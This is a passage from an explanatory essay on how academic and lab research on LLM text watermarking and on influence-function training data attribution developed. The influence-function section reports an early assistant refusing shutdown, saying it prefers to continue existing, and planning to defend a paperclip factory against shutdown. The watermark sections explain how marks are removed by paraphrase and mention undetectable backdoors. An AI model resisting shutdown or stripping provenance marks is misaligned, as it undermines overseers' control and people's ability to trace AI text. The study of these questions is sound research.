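Both claims are right. At any single step, token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ if the key is random. But the key stays the same from one user to the next, so the same four tokens always lead to the same values of *r*. If the model writes "today is cold and" in a thousand weather reports and assigns the same probabilities each time, the software picks the same next word every time. Each report reads normally, but the reports vary less. Aaronson knew that the output became deterministic and suggested mixing in some truly random choices, which would weaken the signal.

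The Stanford researchers instead wanted to preserve the model's exact distribution over long passages, up to a number of tokens fixed in advance. Cryptographers sought a stronger guarantee the same year, while a group in Maryland did not try to preserve the distribution.

### The Maryland scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023, two months after Aaronson's lecture. All six authors were at the University of Maryland, and none is known to have had a safety role at a frontier lab. If they developed their watermark without one, universities didn't need Aaronson's leave of absence to start working on watermarks.

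Their scheme uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a constant to the model's raw score for every green token. The setting the Maryland researchers used most multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. In the earlier two-token example, if only the second token is green, its probability rises from 30 to about 76 percent. If only the first is green, its probability rises from 70 to about 95 percent. Averaged over the two cases, the first token's probability is about 59 percent, down from the original 70.

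The detector counts green tokens. With equal lists, a 200-token text written by a human should contain about 100. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text at 129 or more, a count they calculated would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. They generated some 500 continuations of news articles with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, and found an average of 159.5 green tokens. The test caught 98.4 percent of the watermarked texts. Many of the failures were passages that the model had apparently memorized, where one continuation was so likely that the green list made no difference.

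The same researchers described an even simpler version that bans red tokens. It is easier to detect but produces bad text, since "Obama" may be on the red list when the model has just written "Barack". Adding a constant avoids this, because a token with a large enough lead is chosen even if it is red.

The Maryland researchers cited Aaronson's lecture and wrote that details of his method were "not currently available", though the description suggested that it relied on short runs of tokens. The lecture did leave out details. Aaronson explained the special case of equally likely tokens and called the general case "a little more technical". He gave the full formula in the April interview, three months after their paper appeared, so they could not have copied his rule. Their own rule also works differently, because it changes the probabilities. The lecture might still have encouraged them to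 start or to hurry.

Their work also had older academic roots. Computer scientists had been hiding marks in text since at least 2001, at first by altering the grammatical structure of sentences. In 2017 Fang and colleagues hid messages in a language model's output by dividing the vocabulary at random and allowing only one part at each step, much like the version with banned tokens. Around 2022, models began to write well enough for the problem to matter. In the April interview, Aaronson said other people had independently rediscovered some of his ideas while he was still writing his paper, and that these were "things that people were going to come up with".

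Aaronson's paper on the scheme was slow to appear. The UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023) advertised a talk at his own university that included the scheme. In May 2023, his slides for *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) listed a paper as in preparation, and in August he spoke about watermarking at a Berkeley workshop, according to his blog post *Palate cleanser* (2023). In June 2024, Fu still described the scheme's source as a set of slides with no proofs. Fernandez and colleagues had published a proof by then, and Fu wrote a simpler one for beginners.

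The Maryland paper, by contrast, came with code and won an award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Shichang Zhang (2023), in slides also called *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, borrowed material from both schemes and described Aaronson's research as concurrent, which seems fair. A university without a lab connection would have learned about watermarking in early 2023 from Maryland, and in more detail than Aaronson and OpenAI had made public.

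### Undetectable watermarks

Aaronson's influence is easier to see in cryptography. In 2023 Miranda Christ of Columbia, Sam Gunn of Berkeley and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University defined what it means for a watermark to be undetectable. As *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, explains, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can choose each new prompt after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

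An undetectable watermark also cannot make answers worse in any way that a practical test could detect, because that test would distinguish the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one. The definition is limited to efficient algorithms because an observer with unlimited computing power could always find the difference.

Aaronson's scheme fails this test, since an observer can give the same prompt again and again and see that the choices repeat. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid the repetition:

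1. The model first writes normally, with true randomness, while the software keeps track of how improbable the text so far was.
2. Once the text is improbable enough, the software uses that block as a seed. If the block had a chance of one in 2^100, for example, the model will practically never write it again.
3. The software uses the seed and the key to generate the pseudorandom numbers for the tokens that follow.

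Each new seed produces new numbers, so no pattern builds up across answers. The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which underlie most of cryptography. But a short answer may end before the watermark begins, and if someone edits the block, the seed changes and the detector computes the wrong numbers for everything that depended on it.

Christ and Gunn addressed the fragility in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed, but that redundancy normally forms a visible pattern. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look like random strings to anyone without the key, yet someone with the key can recognize them even after some symbols have changed. The decoder must also almost never accept a string unrelated to the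 code.

The software makes a watermark by using a codeword to guide the model's choices. Suppose the model writes in zeros and ones, and the next symbol should be a one with probability 0.7. The software always writes a one where the codeword has a one, and writes a one with probability 0.4 where the codeword has a zero. Ones and zeros are equally common in the codeword, so a one still comes out 70 percent of the time, and the text agrees with the codeword in 80 percent of places. The detector treats the other 20 percent, and any later edits, as errors. When the model is nearly certain of the next symbol, agreement falls close to 50 percent, the level expected by chance, so low-entropy text is still hard to mark.

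The decoder for a simple watermark only has to answer yes or no, and *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) concentrates on codes that do this. Christ and Gunn also showed how to hide longer messages. They encode a short random seed with the pseudorandom code, stretch the seed into a long pseudorandom string, and use that string to disguise a message that an ordinary code already protects. The decoder recovers the seed, removes the disguise and then corrects the errors. For long messages, the combined encoding is almost as compact as the ordinary code alone.

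Gunn had been Aaronson's undergraduate student at Austin. In an October 2025 talk, Aaronson credited Gunn, Christ, Zamir and Barak with insights well beyond his own. Christ and Gunn cited his November 2022 lecture in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), giving an access date of May 2023. That is more than a year before the paper came out, so they probably consulted the lecture while they worked on undetectable watermarks.

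Ideas also moved from universities to the labs. Zamir co-wrote a 2022 paper with three others on planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models, and Aaronson praised it in the same lecture. Zamir was already using cryptography to hide things in AI models when Aaronson first spoke publicly about watermarks. In 2021, Kaptchuk and colleagues had adapted cryptographic methods for secret messages to text from language models, although the sender and receiver both needed the same model.

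Watermarking as a topic does not count as something professors brought back from the labs, because the Maryland group took it up without a lab role. There is a better case for the aim of watermarking a model without changing its output distribution. Aaronson worked it out at OpenAI, and the researchers who developed it furthest had read his lecture. Cryptographers would probably have reached it anyway, given what Zamir and others were already doing, so his lab role at most made it happen sooner. The idea also reached Berkeley and Columbia through a public talk he gave five months into his leave, so its spread there did not depend on his return to a university.

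### Later university work

Some later work depends on Aaronson's scheme more directly. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024) proposes another way of choosing tokens, with a watermark designed by analogy with his. In the paper's experiments, text produced this way was more predictable to a language model (a common measure of fluency) than text from the Gumbel version, and the watermark was as easy to detect.

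Aaronson also told Filan that he did not know how to build a watermark that anyone could check with a public key but only the company could insert. Six months later, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) presented such a scheme in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. It hides a digital signature in the text by generating several candidate passages and keeping one that carries the right bits. A revised version, retitled *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), cites a talk Aaronson gave at a cryptography conference in August 2023. The team knew his work by the time of the revision, but they hardly needed him to suggest the question, because public-key signatures are a familiar tool.

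The research has since moved well away from the Gumbel scheme. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) studies codes that must survive even errors chosen by someone who knows the secret key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company can issue different detection keys, each working only for outputs that meet a certain policy. Outputs outside that policy look the same as ordinary text to the key's holder. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) introduce watermarking to students through pseudorandom functions, starting with simple schemes that fail.

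### A limit on every watermark

Barak coauthored *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which proves that strong watermarking is impossible under assumptions that he and his coauthors considered natural. A watermark is strong in this sense if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and can make random changes that often preserve quality. It also assumes that enough of these changes would lead to a nearly random choice among all the good answers. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

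To be useful, a detector must rarely flag text written without the model, so nearly all the good answers to a given prompt must count as unmarked. An attacker who ends up with a nearly random good answer will therefore almost certainly have an unmarked one. The theorem also applies to undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes, because their guarantees cover only a limited amount of damage to the text, and the attacker can rewrite any amount of it while keeping the answer good.

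The Maryland researchers had argued that an attacker must rewrite the text with a weaker model and accept worse prose, because someone with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked one. The theorem weakens this argument, since judging an answer can be much easier than writing it. Barak had made the same point in his Harvard lecture that April. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also removed the watermarks of three text schemes, including Maryland's, with only a minor loss of quality.

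Whether the assumptions hold depends on the task. There are countless good essays on a Shakespeare play, and a writer could plausibly get from one to almost any other by small changes. A short proof or piece of code may have only a few good versions, with no easy path between them, although such text also has little room for a watermark.

In a talk that December, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) said that weak watermarks can still be useful. For instance, they can catch a student who pastes an answer unchanged, or help a company keep its own output out of its training data. The paper lists Harvard as his only affiliation, and the earliest date he has publicly given for working part time at OpenAI is almost two years later. Unless he started there much earlier, his own role at a lab did not contribute to this result.

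### SynthID and OpenAI's decision

Google DeepMind was the first frontier lab to put a comparable watermark into a major product. Google DeepMind (2024) described its text version of SynthID in May, warning that it was no "silver bullet", and Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) published the method that October in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Aaronson calls the method "extremely similar" to what he had proposed.

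SynthID chooses each token through a tournament. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The weather today is cold and", for which a model might give "grey" a 50 percent probability, "overcast" 30, "gloomy" 15 and "cloudy" 5. A function of the key and the preceding text assigns each word three bits, such as 1, 0, 1 for "grey" and 0, 1, 0 for "overcast". The software then draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so "grey" appears several times, and pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first bit advances, and either candidate can advance from a tie. The second and third rounds compare the second and third bits. In the example, "grey" beats "overcast" in the final because its third bit is 1.

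The detector recomputes each word's three bits and averages the number of ones per word. Words without a watermark have 1.5 ones on average, and tournament winners have more. Raschka says the main purpose of the tournament is to make detection require less computation.

Aaronson's description is right about the principle. Both schemes leave the network unchanged, replace the random draw with one that depends on a key and the preceding tokens, and detect the watermark by adding up scores without the prompt. SynthID has one mode that preserves the model's probabilities, as the Gumbel scheme does, and another that gives up some quality for a stronger signal. But Aaronson's scheme always picks the same token from the same numbers, while SynthID's tournament starts from a fresh random draw of candidates and so keeps some variety.

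According to Nature Asia's summary of tests by Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID's watermark was easier to detect than those of existing methods on several publicly available models, and about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini showed no loss of quality in the mode that preserves the probabilities. Aaronson's idea had been public for almost two years when the paper appeared, so DeepMind could have drawn on it, but similarity alone does not prove that it did. Even if it did, the idea would have passed between two labs, not to a university.

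OpenAI never used the scheme, although its engineers had a working prototype before ChatGPT came out. In November 2022, Aaronson hoped to see it in future GPT releases. In April 2023, OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons, and in May 2024 Aaronson planned to spend his last months there "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". He noted that interest had recently picked up at OpenAI and other companies, and among legislators in the US and Europe.

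He later explained that OpenAI had worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. He wanted the watermark deployed, and his account may reflect that. OpenAI may have given more weight to other problems, such as how easily translation defeats the watermark. But the commercial worry makes sense. A watermark mostly benefits teachers, readers and others who do not pay for ChatGPT, while some paying customers would rather not have their text identified. A company that adds one while its rivals don't could lose business without greatly reducing the amount of unmarked text.

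### Marking and detection in late 2026

A law that binds all the companies at once changes that calculation. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*.

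Anthropic announced that month that it would watermark Claude's text with a version of SynthID's method. The watermark applies to texts of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and contains nothing that identifies the user. Business Standard's *Claude AI Watermark* reported that the watermark covers models launched on or after August 2 and applies worldwide. Older models have a transition period, and Anthropic said it was working on adding the watermark to them.

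OpenAI's position on text is less clear. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reported that OpenAI, like Google, had adopted SynthID for images but described text as "a different story". The company now has a legal reason to mark ChatGPT's text too, and could do so with Aaronson's scheme, SynthID's or another.

For teachers, the main obstacle is still access to detectors. Aaronson complained in late 2025 that people had to apply to Google to use its detector and that Google granted access sparingly, while his colleagues kept asking him how to tell whether students had cheated. In August 2026 Anthropic promised a detection service for outsiders within months. Companies have reason to limit access, because a student with unrestricted use of a detector could keep editing an essay until it passed. The research on public keys and on keys with policies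 attached is partly about this problem, but the frontier labs have adopted a simpler scheme with a secret key.

Even an open detector would not settle many cases. Raschka suspects that some people will remove the mark by running Claude's text through a weaker model on their own computers, and get worse text as a result. Anthropic warns that the mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, so text without it may still have come from Claude. A student who writes an essay alone and asks Claude only to proofread it may also hand in a watermarked text, so the mark does not prove that Claude was the author.

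## Tracing model behaviour to training data with influence functions

Training data attribution, Grosse's subject at Anthropic, can help explain why a model gave a surprising answer. Suppose a chatbot objects when a user threatens to shut it down. It may be imitating robots from science fiction, or it may have worked out that it can't achieve anything once it's off. The second would worry safety researchers far more, but they can't tell which is right from the objection alone.

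An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if a given example had been left out of its training data. Measuring this directly means retraining the model from the start without that example, and doing so for every document in a language model's training data would take millions of training runs. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

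### The formula and a worked example

Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize *J*, the average loss over *N* training examples. The loss *L* of an example measures how badly the model predicts it. To find the influence of one example, *z*, give it a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes *J*(*θ*) + *εL*(*z*, *θ*). At the minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero:

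∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

When *ε* changes, *θ* has to change too, or the equation would no longer hold. Differentiating both sides with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to zero, gives

*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how the training loss curves. Where the loss curves steeply, one example can move the parameters only a little before the model gets worse on the rest of the data. Researchers usually care about some quantity *f* that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of a sentence. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on *f* is about

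−∇*f* · (*H* + *λI*)⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The damping term *λ* is a small positive number that adds curvature in every direction (*I* is the identity matrix). Without it, *H* would be impossible to invert if the loss were flat in any direction. Each example has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so multiplying the influence by −1/*N* gives the predicted effect of removing *z*.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is simple enough to check by hand. Let *θ* be the estimate of the mean, and let the loss for each number *x* be ½(*x* − *θ*)². The average loss is smallest at 4, which is the mean. The formula then predicts the effect of removing the 10:

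1. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so *H* is 1.
2. The gradient of the loss for the number 10 is 4 − 10, or −6.
3. The quantity of interest is *θ* itself, so ∇*f* is 1. With no damping, the influence is −1 × 1 × (−6), or 6.
4. Multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted shift of −1.5.

The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true shift is −2. The predicted shift of −1.5 is too small because the formula extends a straight line from the current dataset and treats the curvature as fixed. Removing the 10 reduces the curvature from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives exactly −2.

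For smaller changes, the error almost disappears. Reducing the weight of the 10 by a tenth moves the mean by −0.154, and the formula predicts −0.15. In a dataset with a thousand copies of each number, removing a single 10 moves the mean by −0.0015, as predicted. Damping makes the prediction for the original example worse. With *λ* at 0.25, the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the mean by only −1.2.

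### Influence functions in neural networks

Unlike the mean, which has a single best value that anyone can calculate exactly, a neural network usually has many equally good settings of its parameters, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. In 2020 Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of retraining and concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous".

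Grosse's group in Toronto explained the mismatch differently. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides it into five parts. Three come from differences between the two procedures: retraining starts from random parameters while the formula starts from the finished network, damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, and retraining a network that had not finished learning improves it in ways unrelated to the missing example. The other two are real errors, from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. In tests ranging from regression to language modelling, these errors were usually at most a tenth the size of the differences in procedure.

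Influence functions, in their view, fairly accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people thought they were estimating, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it, researchers take the trained network, change the weight of one example and let the parameters adjust, with one penalty for changing the network's other predictions and another for moving far from the original parameters. This problem has a definite solution even for a half-trained network. The formula stays the same except that *H* is replaced by the Gauss-Newton matrix *G*, an approximation to *H* that never has negative curvature.

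It is less clear whether the PBRF is worth knowing. A reader of the online tutorial *Influence functions* objected that someone trying to interpret a model wants to know what retraining without the example would do. Its author replied that the local answer still shows what kind of information a model takes from similar data, but conceded that it would miss data that set off a sudden change earlier in training. That limitation hardly matters for finding mislabelled examples, one of the uses the Toronto researchers had in mind, but it matters more for finding out where a dangerous ability came from.

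### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. The curvature matrix they use has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have more than 10²¹ entries. Earlier researchers used an iterative method that avoided constructing the matrix, but it could take thousands of steps for each output they wanted to explain, and each step required at least as much computation as a gradient.

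Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical with an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Martens and Grosse had published the original version, K-FAC, in 2015 as a way to train networks faster, and George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. It works in four steps:

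1. EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own, much smaller curvature matrix.
2. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs. The layer's matrix is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the inputs and one from those gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices have a million each.
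3. The small matrices determine a set of directions in which the parameters can move. K-FAC also takes its estimate of the curvature in each direction from them, but EK-FAC measures that curvature separately, which corrects some of the error from the second step.
4. Adding *λ* to each measured curvature and dividing by the result gives the damped inverse that the formula needs.

The researchers have to fit EK-FAC only once per model. After that, preparing a new query takes a few matrix multiplications.

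The other step that required a lot of computation was calculating ∇*L*(*z*) for the training text. Doing this for the whole training set would cost as much as training the model, which was millions of dollars, and the standard procedure repeated it for each query. Grosse and his co-authors first tried to narrow the search with TF-IDF, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This reduced the candidates to 10,000 text sequences per query, but it excluded any sequence that expressed related ideas in different words.

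Query batching avoids that bias. The gradient of a training sequence is the same whatever the query, so the researchers can compute it once and compare it with many queries. This takes a lot of memory, because each query needs a set of numbers as large as the model. The team compressed each set to a rank-32 approximation with almost no loss of accuracy. For a layer with a million weights, this means storing 64,000 numbers instead of a million. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said they could run about 50 queries at a time.

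They still used the filtered results to decide how much unfiltered text to search. They estimated that, for most queries, searching about 5 million unfiltered sequences would turn up ten as influential as the top ten from filtering. They searched at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long.

The study covered four Anthropic models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers checked their estimates against the PBRF instead. On small networks for regression and image classification, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. Both were more accurate than multiplying the gradients together without the curvature. The pattern was the same for the 810-million-parameter model on five queries. However, Grosse and colleagues did not report this check for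 the three larger models, where they made their most interesting findings. They also did not examine how well the PBRF describes what happens in training.

### What the Anthropic study found

The connection between a query and its most influential training text is more abstract in larger models. In one query, an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to a shutdown and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared little with the query except a few words. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another, about an Israeli governing coalition, included the phrase "continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew can't stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

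A similar pattern appeared across languages. The researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English sequences that had most influenced the original. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translations. In the largest, Grosse said in his talk, they had as much influence on the translations as on the original.

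In another query, the assistant answered a question about making paperclips with a plan to defend its factory against attempts to shut down production. The top sequences for the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, many of them about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI single-mindedly makes paperclips at everyone's expense. Grosse and his co-authors concluded that the assistant was probably imitating such writing rather than planning. They called this weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many examples that none would rank near the top. In his talk, Grosse added that the assistant did not respond this way when asked about staplers. This supports imitation, since a model that had worked out the plan itself should be able to apply it to staplers too.

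The researchers also found little sign that the assistant was copying its training text. No training sequence had an influence above 1 on any of the eight queries they plotted. At that level, adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data would make the whole response about 2.7 times as likely. The top 1 percent of sequences still accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers tested it on six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top results always contained the passage itself. The method could still have missed subtler forms of memorization.

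The effect of word order has the best support, because other researchers tested it by training a model. In the Anthropic study, text that mentioned the first president of the United States and then George Washington influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the United States was". Text with the name first did not seem to help. The researchers then invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured the influence of different sentences about him. Rewording made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and deleting the rest of the sentence did not reduce it further, so the remaining influence evidently came from the name alone.

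Owain Evans and his co-authors later trained GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it in the other. The model did no better than chance, a result they called the reversal curse. Influence functions had pointed to this weakness in how language models learn before anyone confirmed it by training.

The paper acknowledges limits to all these results. The calculations leave out the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the training text. Although many of the queries came from a fine-tuned assistant, the calculations used smaller models that had not been fine-tuned. The results can therefore show where the ability to give a certain answer may have come from, but not why the finished assistant gave that answer rather than another.

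### What Anthropic added and what returned to Toronto

Most of the method came from universities. K-FAC was published seven years before Grosse started at Anthropic in 2022, a date given in his biography for a Stanford talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*. The 2022 paper that introduced the PBRF lists only Toronto, the nearby Vector Institute and MIT as affiliations. All three core researchers on the 2023 study were affiliated with Toronto, and Grosse said the study relied heavily on Juhan Bae's doctoral work. In a March 2023 seminar at Cambridge, *Studying Neural Net Generalization through Influence Functions*, he presented the Toronto theory and the results on language models as one line of research. Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) announced the paper five months later.

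Anthropic contributed the models, their training text, the computing power and much of the engineering. Nelson Elhage, who worked there, built the core infrastructure. A university group could have tested EK-FAC on a smaller public model but would probably have missed the main finding, because the abstract connections became clear only in the larger models. The study is a good example of work that a professor could not easily do outside a lab. By itself, it is a product of the lab, like Duvenaud's paper on sabotage.

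Some of the benefit reached universities through publication, without Grosse having to bring anything back in person. The online tutorial includes code to run the method on a small image classifier and a two-layer language model. The Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* summarizes the 2022 and 2023 papers for people learning interpretability. By 2026 researchers could use open software such as Bergson or *dattri-LLM* (2026) for attribution in large language models.

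A better candidate for something brought back is the question of how to attribute behaviour to a particular stage of training. A chatbot first learns from a huge collection of text and is then fine-tuned, but an influence function uses only the final parameters, so it can't separate the two stages. The 2023 paper called this limitation an important problem to work on. In his talk that December, Grosse said that if language models ever schemed against people, the cause would probably be an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

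The following May, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for the problem in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through each step of training instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum. All four authors were at Toronto or the Vector Institute. Grosse also listed Anthropic as an affiliation, and another author listed NVIDIA.

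The four numbers show the difference. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and training takes one gradient step of size ½. The average gradient is −4, so the estimate moves to 2, halfway to the mean. If training stops there, the influence formula predicts that removing the 10 would shift the estimate by −2. But repeating the step without the 10's contribution, while still dividing by four, moves the estimate to 0.75. That is a shift of −1.25 from 2, which is exactly what differentiating the step itself gives.

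Real training has so many steps that storing the parameters from every step can take too much space. The Toronto method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each. Bae and his co-authors needed six saved copies of the model in their experiments and again used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than existing methods on several kinds of task, particularly when training had several stages or had stopped early.

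Bae and his co-authors measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, rank the subsets by the actual result, and compare that ranking with the predicted one. A perfect match scores 1. Bae's team used 100 subsets and trained up to 100 models on each, so a single test could require 10,000 training runs, which nobody could do with a frontier model.

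The interest in separate training stages plausibly counts as something Grosse brought back from Anthropic. It was absent from the group's 2022 paper, and it followed a limitation that he and his students had met at Anthropic, where they had answers from a fine-tuned assistant but could analyze only models without fine-tuning. The case for the unrolling technique is weaker, because Hara and colleagues had used it in 2019 and the Toronto group already knew that unfinished training was a problem. Grosse continued to pursue the question about training stages after the paper. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, his project as a 2024 fellow includes finding out which properties of a model change during a stage of training. But the evidence for a link to Anthropic is mostly the order of events, and the Toronto group might have reached the same question as fine-tuned chatbots became common.

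### The MIT line of research

In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues at MIT took a different approach to attribution. They trained many models on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a simple function, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training data. This method measures the data's effect directly but needs a great many training runs. In 2023 Park and colleagues from the same group published TRAK, which avoids most of those runs by comparing compressed gradients. Madry co-authored both papers. The first came out before he set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, so this research did not begin with his role there.

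*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) combines the MIT approach with influence functions. It calculates the influence of each example exactly, by differentiating backward through the entire training run. It then predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual influences. This is still a straight-line approximation, as in the example of the mean, but it has no error from approximating the curvature or from assuming that training has finished.

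They removed random 1 percent subsets of the training data and compared their predictions with results from models retrained on the rest. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they trained on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than random guessing. The existing methods included TRAK and the EK-FAC approach from the Anthropic study.

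The gap is large, but the test somewhat favours MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data to predict how one specific model would have turned out. The older methods are designed to predict the average over many random training runs, so some of their error here comes from that difference in purpose. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, where small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and standard procedures sometimes have to be adjusted. The test also measured the combined effect of removing many random examples. The result is a good reason to doubt EK-FAC's numerical scores, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC fails at the Anthropic study's task of finding a few relevant documents among 10 million.

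MAGIC's main drawback is that each query needs a separate pass back through training, which takes about as much compute as the training itself. A batch of 50 queries, which the Anthropic team could handle in one search, would take roughly as much compute as 50 training runs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, found a way to reduce the number of passes. A single pass can calculate the influence of every example on a weighted combination of queries. They can estimate the influences for all the individual queries from a few well-chosen combinations, with an extra forward pass for each combination. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the influence scores themselves, and another, SPELL, is designed to predict the effects of removing data. Each did better than the alternatives at its own goal, on a small image classifier and on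 a language model with 92 million parameters. The largest model in the Anthropic study was more than 500 times bigger, so exact attribution is still far from practical at a frontier lab.

### Doubts about reliability

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they "consistently perform poorly in most settings". They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. MAGIC deals with the first two problems, but the third is harder to remove, because even an accurate prediction of a small change in loss may not show whether the model would have written something different.

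Some newer methods try to improve the approximations or avoid them. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) aims for a more accurate inverse than EK-FAC alone provides. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids the curvature matrix. It trains one copy of the model toward the output in question and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges that the original form of influence functions works badly in practice and presents the PBRF from the 2022 Toronto paper as a remedy. But the PBRF only clarifies what the estimates mean. It does not make them better predictions of retraining.

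A high score can also mislead even if the calculation is accurate. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that evaluations on language models' original training data had not checked whether high-scoring examples had the property researchers wanted to explain. A document might score highly because it shares a format or a few common phrases with the query. In the invented example of Zorald Pfaff, the Anthropic team dealt with this by changing one feature of a sentence at a time. For the shutdown and paperclip queries, the evidence was less direct. The researchers read the top sequences for a common theme and discarded some results as spurious because nearly all the influence fell on a few tokens. They also asked crowdworkers who did not know the experiment's purpose to interpret the sequences for seven queries. The workers considered most of the top sequences relevant, but a relevant document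 is not necessarily the cause of an answer.

A more practical test is to change the influential examples and see whether the model behaves differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores have often poorly predicted the effects of deleting examples or giving them more weight. Its fine-tuning experiments compare those changes with rewriting the responses in the same examples. This comparison may be more useful for safety work than a ranking of examples, since a lab that finds the source of an unwanted behaviour will want to know what to do with the data.

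The choice of test affects which method looks best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of how well a method predicts the results of retraining from tests of whether it can find documents known to support a fact. A method that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other. This could also matter outside research, because attribution might one day help decide how much an AI company owes the owners of its training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to support it.

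## Complexity theory problems taken from alignment research

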